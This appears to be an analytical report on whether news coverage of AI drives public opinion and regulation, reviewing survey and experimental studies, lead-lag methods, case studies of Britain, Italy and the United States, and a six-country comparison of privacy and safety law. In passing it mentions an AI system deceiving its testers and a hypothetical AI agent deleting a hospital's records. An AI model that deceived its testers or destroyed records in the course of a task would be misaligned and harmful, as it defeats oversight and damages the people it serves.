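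Coverage might make people see AI as an important issue, want more regulation of it, or want rules on one risk ahead of another. These effects can occur separately. Someone could come to rank AI among the country's main problems and still oppose any new law, or want stricter law without caring whether it covers personal data or loss of control. Of the three, only a preference between risks could explain why a government would regulate privacy closely and neglect catastrophic risks.

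### Importance: a Swedish election

Some of the best evidence that coverage makes an issue seem important comes from Sweden, though it does not concern AI. Shehata and Strömbäck (2013), in *Not (Yet) a New Era of Minimal Effects*, questioned the same 1,612 people in mid-August 2010 and again just after the September election. They also coded 1,158 political stories from the last three weeks of the campaign, 298 from three television news programmes and the rest from four newspapers.

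They gave each person an exposure score for every issue. They multiplied how often the person followed each outlet, from 0 for never to 1 for daily, by the share of that outlet's coverage that went to the issue, then added up the results for all seven outlets. Someone who watched one bulletin every day and followed nothing else would score 0.1 on immigration if the bulletin gave it a tenth of its coverage. The researchers then tested whether people with higher scores came to rate the issue as more important, after allowing for their rating in August, political interest, left-right position, age, sex, education and income.

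| Issue | Share of coverage | Average importance in August (1 to 7) | In September | Did exposure raise a person's rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 16.4% | 6.17 | 6.20 | No |
| Health insurance | 10.6% | 5.26 | 5.52 | Yes |
| Immigration | 8.8% | 4.75 | 5.02 | Yes |
| Education | 8.6% | 5.96 | 5.96 | Yes |
| Environment | 5.2% | 5.35 | 5.29 | Yes |
| Health care | 5.1% | 6.00 | 5.95 | No |
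| Crime | 5.1% | 5.17 | 5.06 | No |
| Taxes | 3.3% | 5.22 | 5.17 | No |

Unemployment received the most coverage, but its importance rating barely changed, probably because it was already near the top of the scale. Most of the other results fit agenda-setting, but the division between heavily and lightly covered issues is unclear. The environment received almost as much coverage as health care and crime, yet of the three, exposure affected only the environment's rating.

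Other factors could also explain the rise in the averages. Only one tabloid gave health insurance much space, and the other outlets ignored it, so news coverage alone is very unlikely to have raised its importance across the whole sample. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, won their first seats in parliament at that election, and their campaign could have increased both coverage of immigration and concern about it. The individual results are more persuasive because they compare people who lived through the same campaign but followed different news.

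The effects were modest. For immigration, each point of exposure was associated with a rise of 0.70 on the seven-point scale. If every outlet gave immigration 8.8 per cent of its coverage, someone who followed all seven daily would rate it about 0.43 points higher than someone who followed none. Watching a single bulletin every day would add 0.06 points. If AI took up 1 per cent of the news and the same relationship held, someone who followed all seven outlets daily would rate it only 0.05 points higher.

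Using several online news sites weakened the effect, which matters now that more people get news online. Swedish data on 12 issues show very little sign that the influence of traditional news media declined between 1992 and 2014, but the data end well before ChatGPT's release. Sweden's main television channels have public service duties and no party allegiance, so the results are more likely to hold for British television than for American cable.

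On technical subjects, voters may adopt politicians' views. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Sören Holmberg which found that on computers and robotics, an issue in the 1980s and 1990s, Swedish voters followed their parties' representatives rather than the reverse.

### Support for regulation

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, examined whether news changes support for AI law. They first analysed American media coverage of AI and elites' public signals about it. Then, in a representative survey of Americans, they randomly varied the content and source of a media message and measured support for policies regulating AI. They pre-registered the experiment, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not quietly change the question to fit the results.

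The messages dealt with racial bias in decision-making, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models, three prominent themes in the previous year's coverage. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not identify who changed their minds. The study is therefore early evidence, more useful for its design than as a measure of how far news moves opinion. It also omits the comparison that matters most here, because none of the three themes is data protection or catastrophic risk. Even a large effect would show only that news about bias, jobs or large language models can change support for AI rules.

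An online experiment on AI's environmental effects produced clearer results. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology, while positive messages did the reverse. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. News that focuses on AI's opportunities could therefore reduce support for regulation. But people already know what environmental regulation looks like, so they may find it easier to connect a worrying story about the environment to a law than one about an AI system deceiving its testers, which has no familiar remedy.

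### Fear of one risk or another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most detailed experiments on competing AI risks, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three pre-registered experiments took place between February and June 2024 with 10,800 online participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

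Hoes and Gilardi were testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms happening now. These are the effects of the catastrophic headlines, compared with the control group:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
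| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harms are | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjusted P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong, corrected for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses.

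An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, though in June the effect was clear only on the five-point scale, not on a ten-point one. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in May, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

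For countries where news coverage centres on privacy, the reverse question is whether headlines about everyday harms make people care less about catastrophe. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read such headlines, but the regression results in their article cover only the effects of the catastrophic ones. They also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI and others whether they supported AI governance policies, but the article concentrates on the risk ratings and gives no results for either. Their data are public, so other researchers could check both.

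Asking people to rate each risk separately does not show which one they would prioritize. A person who has just read about extinction might become more concerned about both extinction and bias, as participants did in February, and that would not help a legislature with time for one bill choose between them. A better test would show people different bulletins and then ask them to divide 100 new inspectors between a data-protection office and an AI safety office. If people who saw the privacy bulletin assigned more inspectors to the data-protection office than other participants did, that would be evidence of a preference between risks. No published experiment on AI news appears to have tried this.

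*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that frightening coverage makes the public want rules on catastrophic risks. It tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that nearby harms raised more concern than extinction did. It also argues that there is little strong evidence that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which attracted heavy coverage, increased public interest in regulation. These findings are compatible with the headline experiments, since a story can persuade people that AI might cause a catastrophe without persuading them to do anything about it.

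An older experiment suggests that people come to news coverage with strong images of AI. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a University of Delaware master's thesis written before most people had used a chatbot, coded 64 items from three American newspapers and CNN. Social progress was the most common frame, appearing in 43 items, while 21 framed AI as science running out of control. Nine mentioned fictional AI, most often the *Terminator* films.

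She then gave 176 students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One stressed benefits, one stressed dangers, one included both and one included neither. The only effect on attitudes was that students who read both sides felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. She ran about three dozen tests, and chance alone would probably produce one or two such effects.

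The version about dangers dealt mostly with privacy, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. Yet when Obozintsev asked students what came to mind about AI, most in every group described a threat to humanity, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Reading about privacy had apparently not replaced that image. The students all attended one university and were given a single article, and Obozintsev did not check that they had read it. Still, the result suggests that a fear-centred frame may draw on ideas an audience already has, while a privacy frame has to compete with them.

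Text may also be a poor stand-in for television. In Germany, a news-style article about AI's progress produced more trust in AI than one about its risks, but the effects were modest. A television bulletin might have a stronger effect if it showed robots or a frightened victim, or a weaker one if viewers were cooking while it was on. Participants in headline experiments also read five stories on one subject and answered questions immediately, while a television viewer sees one AI item among a dozen others and is polled weeks later, if at all.

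### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Legislators can respond to a message even if voters haven't changed their minds. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, tested this in late 2021 by emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. The emails came from a think tank, not a broadcaster, and invited legislators to a webinar.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails described only the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. In their account for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff explain that one story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested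 because of facial recognition.

They measured engagement by whether anyone clicked the links to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, a gap too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 per cent of offices in the control group had engaged, for example, 13.4 per cent of those sent stories would have.

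The ethical version drew as much engagement as the competitive one, regardless of the legislator's party. This is some evidence against the idea that American legislators engage with AI only when it is presented as a source of economic growth. But neither version dealt with catastrophic risk, and some of the clicks may have come from legislators' assistants. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources and in states with less experience of AI legislation.

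Attention can also work against a proposal. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) reports that stories about public investment in childcare could reduce state legislators' support for it. A legislator who opens an email about Robert Williams might conclude that police need better facial recognition rather than less of it. Television also differs from email because a legislator who sees a report on the evening news knows that voters have seen it too. That might make a broadcast more persuasive than a think tank's message, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

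*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) followed up with a survey of the same legislatures. Only 129 offices answered, about 2 per cent of those contacted, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. Democratic and Republican respondents both tended to support AI legislation, including some of the more contentious kinds of regulation.

That agreement later narrowed, which Jacobson and colleagues think happened partly because AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. Before then, a bill's supporters could choose the policy area where it would meet least resistance, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". News frames could have a similar effect, for instance by presenting facial recognition as a policing matter instead of a consumer one. The emails went out in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most politicians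 had a party line on AI. Offices that responded alike then might divide by party today, especially over extinction risk, which the president has called a hoax.

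## Does coverage lead policy, or follow it?

The emails to state legislators showed that a message can win an office's attention. But news coverage isn't randomly assigned to politicians, so researchers who study real coverage mostly look at the order of events. If news about AI regularly increases before politicians start to discuss it, coverage may be influencing them. If it increases afterwards, journalists are probably reporting what politicians have done. Lead-lag analysis tests statistically whether changes in one series regularly come before changes in another.

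### Coming first without causing

Suppose a researcher records how many minutes a country's main bulletins give to AI each week, and how many speeches ministers make about it. The figures are invented:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of AI news | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ministers' speeches on AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

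Coverage leads speeches by a week. The correlation between each week's coverage and the following week's speeches is 0.99, where 1 would mean that speeches rise and fall exactly as coverage did the week before. The correlation is −0.25 within the same week, and −0.43 between each week's speeches and the following week's coverage.

Television may have pushed the ministers into speaking, but the same numbers could arise in other ways. Perhaps an AI agent deleted a hospital's records in week 3, reporters covered it that evening, and the ministry took a week to write a speech it would have given anyway. Or perhaps ministers plan their speeches a month ahead and brief journalists the week before, so that the speeches cause the coverage even though the coverage comes first.

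Published studies usually go beyond simple correlations and ask whether past coverage improves a forecast of speeches that already uses past speeches:

speeches this week = a + b × speeches last week + c × coverage last week

If c is reliably different from zero, coverage helps to predict speeches. The researcher then swaps the two series to test the opposite direction. This is a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. The name is misleading, because the test would give the same result whether the hospital accident prompted both the coverage and the speeches or a minister spoke in response to the coverage.

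The time step also has to be short enough to show whether coverage or policy changed first. If ministers respond to a story within two days, weekly totals will usually put the story and the response in the same week.

### Tweets, the *New York Times* and Congress

The most detailed lead-lag study of AI policy covers the United States before ChatGPT. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared three sets of texts from January 2017 to December 2019, none of them broadcast material: 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

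Schiff used lists of keywords to detect three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (bias, rights and safety) and competition (AI as a contest with China). One message could contain all three. This method works better for tweets than for long articles, which are likely to include at least one word from each list. Schiff found the innovation frame in 90 per cent of the *Times* articles, and the other two frames in about 68 per cent each. Among the public tweets, 19 per cent contained the innovation frame, 5 per cent the ethics frame and 4 per cent the competition frame.

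The first analysis tested whether one group said more about AI in weeks when another group did. The figures show how much the second group's messages rose when the first group's rose by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a busy one. Figures in bold are statistically significant by the usual test.

| | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
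| Public to Congress | **22.4%** | **20.2%** | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| Congress to public | **2.4%** | **1.7%** | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| *Times* to Congress | **13.1%** | **18.0%** | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress to *Times* | **8.5%** | **9.0%** | 6.1% | 1.2% |

The public's tweets had the strongest link with those of Congress. This link was much stronger than the one between the *Times* and Congress on AI in general, but only slightly stronger on AI's economic side. The *Times* and the public had no reliable effect on each other.

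Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the *Times* wrote more about it, and the reverse was also true. This would be expected if both were reacting to the same events, such as the White House's order on AI in February 2019. The analysis compares messages within the same week, so it cannot show which came first.

Schiff therefore ran a second analysis that included all three groups at once and measured effects over the following weeks. Public attention still predicted attention in Congress, accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of its variation. Congress had no such effect on the public. The *Times* seemed to have a smaller effect on Congress, but the margin of error included zero. So the study offers, at best, suggestive evidence that news coverage leads American legislators.

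The effects are also small in absolute terms. A 22 per cent rise is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, and the rise linked to the *Times* is less than one. The percentages may be too high, because the study's weekly averages are lower than its totals imply. For example, 5,773 articles over three years is about 37 a week, but the study uses an average of 18.56.

The public's tweets about ethics did not reliably predict those of Congress, but members of Congress posted only two or three tweets a week on the ethics of AI, too few to separate a moderate effect from chance. The estimated effect, 13.1 per cent, is as large as the *Times*'s overall effect, which was statistically significant. Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets in three years, while its share of public tweets grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8, so something other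 than the hashtag's users must have driven most of the growth in Congress. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff's doctoral dissertation (2022), concludes that experts mainly drove the early American AI agenda.

People who use #AI on Twitter are not a representative sample of voters, and many of them probably work in technology. Schiff cites research by Pablo Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that Congress modestly followed more attentive groups but did not follow the general public. The two results may agree, because people who tag their messages #AI are paying attention to the subject.

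The study does not cover catastrophic risk, which Schiff notes became a prominent frame only later. Researchers could now repeat it for 2023 to 2026, using television captions instead of the *Times* and parliamentary speeches instead of tweets.

### Surveillance laws and health budgets

Studies of other subjects come closer to measuring real decisions because they use laws and budgets. In *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news*, Sheshadri and Singh (2019) looked for periods when the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* published many similar articles on a subject. They identified eight laws, seven American and one British, that these bursts of news helped to predict.

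Two of the subjects concern privacy. Articles on surveillance rose by 282 per cent in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying, and 31 of that year's 48 articles were mainly about him. Two years later, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which limited the collection of telephone records. News about children's privacy more than doubled between 1991 and 1998, the year Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

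These cases fit the idea that coverage leads to privacy law, but the study selected them in a way that favours that idea. Sheshadri and Singh began with laws that had passed, then kept the subjects whose news coverage showed a burst. Their sample excludes subjects that had a burst of news but no law, so the study cannot show how often heavy coverage produces legislation.

The timing is also not entirely clear. For children's privacy, coverage peaked in the same year that the law passed, so some of the articles were probably about the law. Sheshadri and Singh tested whether politicians had moved first by counting mentions in party platforms, and found no effect. But parties publish platforms only every four years, and the researchers filled in the years between with a straight line. In the surveillance case, Congress also had a deadline, because some of the spying powers were due to expire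 in June 2015. Sheshadri and Singh acknowledge that they have not ruled out the possibility that policy influenced coverage.

Two other studies separate the stages of lawmaking. *From GRID to gridlock*, on HIV and AIDS policy in the US Congress, found that members sponsored more bills and passed more laws after surges in media attention. Hearings rose and fell with coverage but responded only to major events. *Legislation by agenda-setting* found that health coverage of BPA, a chemical used in plastics, was related to how likely state legislatures were to consider banning it. Scientists disagreed about the danger of BPA, as they do about AI, but a legislature that wanted to act on BPA had an obvious remedy in a ban.

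Budgets give a stricter test because they follow a calendar. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, studied American spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. Each spring, respondents to a national survey say whether the government spends too much or too little, and Congress usually settles the budget in the autumn. Wlezien and Soroka measured coverage much as Neuner and colleagues had, by the balance of sentences about rising and falling spending, but in 17 newspapers.

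Comparing whole years, they found that public opinion in one year reliably predicted coverage in the next, but coverage did not reliably predict either opinion or budgets. When they split each budget year in half, however, coverage in the first half predicted that year's budget decision almost as strongly as public opinion did, with standardised effects of 0.23 and 0.24. Coverage in the second half tended to follow the decision.

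Still, Wlezien and Soroka conclude that the media mostly reflect opinion and policy, because the apparent effects of coverage disappeared when they measured coverage closer to each decision. The link from opinion to coverage held up in different versions of the analysis. Their evidence that coverage follows policy is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

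The same test would not work for AI policy because there is no annual decision and no yearly survey that repeats the same question. "More" or "less" AI policy is also much harder to count than dollars.

Random assignment can show whether coverage leads or follows, but so far it has done so only for public discussion. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly chosen weeks. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, they report that social media posts on those subjects rose over the week by about 63 per cent of a normal day's volume. No one has yet run a similar experiment with broadcasters' coverage of AI and measured its effect on what ministers say.

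### Who supplies the frames

Even if coverage comes before policy, the frame may have originated with someone who was also talking to the government. British news before ChatGPT is a clear example. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI articles in six mainstream news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

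If a chief executive says the same thing to a reporter on Monday and to a minister on Thursday, a lead-lag test will show news leading policy, even though industry is leading both. Brennen and Nielsen also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, so editors were choosing among the available frames.

Academics wrote the largest share of the 74 Swedish newspaper opinion articles that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, and the frames depended heavily on the author's profession. They classed 11 articles as being about long-term risk, which included threats to human existence. People working in universities wrote ten of these, sometimes with people from industry, and one mathematician wrote four. Computer scientists and politicians wrote none, and most of the politicians' articles did not discuss risk at all.

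In the Swedish study, articles became much more frequent from January 2023, and those about short-term risks increased most. Regulation was one of the most common subjects, including criticism of the EU's plans. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so most Swedish opinion writers were joining a debate about a law that already existed in draft, though they could have influenced the final negotiations.

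Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) argue in *Freezing out* that Canada's traditional media tended to stress AI's benefits and economic potential, and did not convey the controversies found in research. As Bruinsma and colleagues summarise the argument, this coverage served a national effort to promote Canada's AI industry, and journalists were in a weak position compared with technical experts. Canada had announced a national AI strategy in 2017, so the coverage is easier to explain as following policy than as leading it.

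In Brussels, officials put regulation on the news agenda without controlling how journalists framed it. Tolepbergen's master's thesis, *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023), compared 18 European Commission documents with 53 articles from the *Financial Times*, *Politico*, the *Economist* and Reuters, four outlets that EU officials and politicians read closely. All 18 documents presented regulation as desirable, and eight justified it only by AI's benefits. The articles dwelt on harmful consequences and the pace of technical change. In 31 articles, the frame was that the EU should regulate cautiously, if at all, and in the other 22 it was that the EU should go ahead.

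Tolepbergen expected the Commission's frames to dominate the press but found that they did not. One person did the coding, and the thesis compares two sets of texts from the same years without testing which came first. Even so, the result shows why attention and framing need separate tests. The Commission's proposal prompted many of the articles, but the objections in them came from companies, experts and the journalists themselves.

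Existing law can also shape frames. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) examines coverage of the Act in four Spanish digital newspapers from 2020 to 2024. Risk was the most common theme, with 488 coded passages. Legal implications, including comparisons with the GDPR, were second with 473. Data and privacy had 277, and existential or philosophical risk had 32.

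Reporters in the EU can explain a new technology law by comparing it with the privacy law their readers already know, so privacy-centred framing may follow from strict data protection rather than lead to it. The Spanish study cannot test this, because all its articles were about a law in progress. It also found more passages about corporate lobbying (79) than about digital-rights campaigners (62), and one newspaper, *El Español*, mentioned no digital-rights group.

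### Extinction warnings and the British summit, 2023

The British government's decision to hold an AI safety summit came soon after a wave of alarming news, which makes it the best case for the view that broadcasting drives policy on catastrophic risk.

| 2023 | In the news | In government |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Wide coverage of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | White paper proposes a light, "pro-innovation" approach with no new regulator |
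| 24 April | | £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI |
| 2 May | BBC interviews Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google and warns of AI's dangers | |
| 24 May | | Prime minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentions existential threats |
| 30 May | Broadcasters and newspapers report the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction | Sunak says that the government is looking at the issue very carefully |
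| 5 June | Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, discusses AI's dangers on TalkTV, and headlines say AI could kill many people within two years | |
| 7 June | | Government announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | Broadcasters cover the summit | Summit at Bletchley Park |

Whether coverage seems to lead policy depends on the starting date. The government announced the summit eight days after the extinction headlines of 30 May, but it had already funded a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before Hinton spoke to the BBC. Official language had also changed before the statement on extinction appeared. The three company heads who met Sunak on 24 May all signed that statement six days later, so the government and the news media were drawing on the same people.

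The TalkTV interview is an even better example of why coverage that precedes a policy may not have caused it. The alarming broadcast came two days before the announcement, but the interviewee, Clifford, was helping Sunak set up the taskforce. He later said the headlines did not reflect the balance of what he had said.

Coverage may still have mattered. Sunak's reply on 30 May acknowledged that the reports would worry people, which suggests that the coverage put some pressure on him to be seen to act. Its most likely effect was on timing and prominence, which would agree with Wolfe's finding that media attention changes how fast a bill moves more than whether it passes. The summit was also a diplomatic event that required no company to do anything, and a government can arrange such an event much faster than it can pass a law.

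### Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023

In Italy, the decision to restrict ChatGPT came before most of the coverage. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within about a day, and the block became international news.

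The block came only ten days after the leak, which Italian news organisations reported. But the Garante had already acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in early February, before the leak. It seems to have been a specialist body applying its existing powers to a new kind of product. Elected politicians were not driving the decision either. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate.

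Earlier policy prompted most of the policy and news that followed. On 13 April, the EU's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, and Spain's regulator announced its own inquiry. OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data.

The Garante also told OpenAI to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet about how the company used personal data. When the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, it ordered a six-month campaign in the same media. A study that counted privacy items on Italian television in later years could mistake an effect of regulation for its cause if it didn't separate out the messages the regulator had ordered.

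Nobody has published a count of Italian news bulletins for March 2023, so television could have been discussing chatbots and privacy for weeks. Even then, anyone arguing that coverage led policy would still have to explain why the regulator had moved against Replika first.

### American calls to slow down, 2026

The American sequence is the reverse of the Italian one, with intense coverage but no binding decision. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. On 14 September, seven weeks after the letter, the evening bulletins on ABC and NBC led with researchers' warnings.

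Within four days, President Trump had called the fear of extinction a hoax. The networks began covering remedies at the end of the month, after a White House summit on AI, but the administration had declined to offer one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. Neither proposal had become law by early December. Sanders had been campaigning against AI data centres before the September bulletins, so his bill is weak evidence that television changed a legislator's mind.

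A study that started with laws, as Sheshadri and Singh's did, would leave out this episode. A lead-lag test using a single series for American news would mix opposing coverage, since Fox hosts were playing down the warnings while ABC and NBC were leading with them. Comparing a separate series for each channel with each party's statements might show Republicans and Democrats moving with different channels, but it would still be hard to tell whether the parties were following the channels or the channels were following the parties.

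Three months may also be too short a period to judge. Congress took two years to pass the USA Freedom Act after the Snowden revelations, even though newspapers had a named whistleblower, documents and a specific programme that a law could end.

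## Do differences in framing predict differences in regulation?

The hypothesis is that countries whose news gives a risk more weight regulate that risk more. To test it, researchers can measure weight as the share of AI news items that report the risk. They should count only binding duties and their enforcement as regulation, since speeches and strategies take a government little effort. The hypothesis would be weakened if countries with nearly the same coverage had very different laws, or if the countries that report a risk most often were no more likely to regulate it.

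Nobody has coded news bulletins from many countries in the same way, so the closest available test uses the English-language online articles from six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. If the framing of those articles did not predict regulation, television framing could still have an effect.

### Privacy: similar coverage, different laws

The six countries' data-protection laws range from strict and comprehensive to a patchwork. They appear here roughly from strictest to weakest as of late 2026, though the order in the middle is debatable.

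| Country | Main law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The EU's GDPR, which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit | Covers nearly all organisations, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Israel | Privacy Protection Law of 1981, with major amendments from August 2025 | Gives the regulator independence by statute and lets courts award damages without proof of harm |
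| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, with enforcement from July 2021 | Covers public and private bodies, with fines of up to 10 million rand |
| Australia | Privacy Act of 1988 | Covers government agencies and larger businesses, but has long exempted most small ones |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 | Main duties start on 14 May 2027 |
| United States | No comprehensive federal law | 22 states had their own laws by June 2026 |

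Privacy featured in a similar share of articles everywhere, at 14 to 19 per cent of those that reported a harm. Britain and the United States were one percentage point apart, yet Britain has a national privacy law with heavy fines and the United States has none. Israel was more than three points above Britain, but their laws are about equally strict. Differences in the amount of privacy coverage therefore probably don't explain the differences in law.

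A factor that barely varies can still be part of the cause. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbours didn't. Similarly, steady reporting of privacy harms may help sustain data-protection law in all six countries without explaining why those laws differ.

The small gaps in coverage may not be real, since chance would produce gaps this large about one time in five. Counting all the AI articles, including those that reported no harm, does show a real difference. But that measure puts Israel last despite its strict law, and the United States level with South Africa.

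The timing also doesn't fit a causal explanation. The articles begin in January 2022, too late to have influenced a South African law of 2013 or an Australian one of 1988. Israel's parliament approved its amendments in August 2024, but Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Overview of Amendment No 13* (2024) traces them to the founding of the privacy regulator in 2006 and an official report of 2007, followed by unsuccessful bills in 2011 and 2018. India's framework took nearly eight years of deliberation, according to *Dawn of India's new privacy era* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

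Framing may well have influenced regulation through earlier coverage, in decades of stories about data scandals that had nothing to do with AI. Analyzing articles about AI cannot test this.

### AI safety: how much can six countries show?

For AI safety, the comparison needs a statistic that works without a unit of strictness, because a researcher can often say which of two countries has stricter rules but not by how much. Spearman's rank correlation does this. It ranks each country on coverage and again on rules, takes the difference between each country's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For *n* countries with no ties, the correlation is

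ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. With six countries, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the sum divided by 35.

With only six countries, the rank correlation between coverage and rules has to reach about 0.89, positive or negative, to pass the usual two-sided 5 per cent test. Six countries can be ranked in 720 orders, all equally likely if coverage had nothing to do with rules. Only 12 of those orders give a correlation of 0.886 or more, and another 12 give −0.886 or less, so a result that strong would occur by chance 3.3 per cent of the time. For the next possible value down, 0.829, the figure is 5.8 per cent. A positive correlation therefore passes only if the two rankings differ by no more than two separate swaps of countries next to each other in the ranking.

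In the six-country study, articles that reported a harm mentioned AI safety failures most often in Israel and least often in Australia. The United States comes first on binding rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. None of the other five countries seems to have a comparable law.

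| Country | Rank by coverage of safety failures | Rank by binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 4 (tied) |
| United States | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 (tied) |
| South Africa | 4 | 4 (tied) |
| India | 5 | 4 (tied) |
| Australia | 6 | 4 (tied) |

The five countries without such a law share second to sixth place, so each gets the average rank, 4. The short formula doesn't allow for ties, so I used the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, which is 0.39. Even if the United States had also come first on coverage, the correlation would have been only 0.65, so no ranking of coverage can pass the test when just one country has a law.

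A looser ranking might put Britain second, because its AI Security Institute tests advanced models even though no law requires developers to submit to testing. The correlation then ranges from −0.09 to 0.83, depending on how the researcher ranks the other four countries. For privacy, the order of laws in the first table gives a correlation of 0.37 with the harm-reporting articles and 0.14 with all the articles. None of these figures passes the test. The highest, 0.83, falls just short and depends on the ranking most favourable to the hypothesis. Six countries are also too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

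The "safety failures" category also mixes loss of control with ordinary unreliability. National coverage cannot explain which American states passed these laws, because readers in all 50 states can open the same national news sites and only three states have acted.

### Rival explanations

Several other factors could explain why governments do more about personal data than about catastrophic or agentic risk. Where we should expect the widest gap depends on which factors are responsible.

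| Explanation | Gap between data protection and catastrophic risk | Rules on agentic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data-protection authorities | Wide where an established authority exists, then narrower as AI regulators gain powers | Early action when an agent mishandles personal data, little otherwise |
| Legal tradition | Wide where courts treat privacy as a right | Slow adaptation of contract and negligence law |
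| Domestic AI industry | Widest where the leading developers are based | Weak for the same reason |
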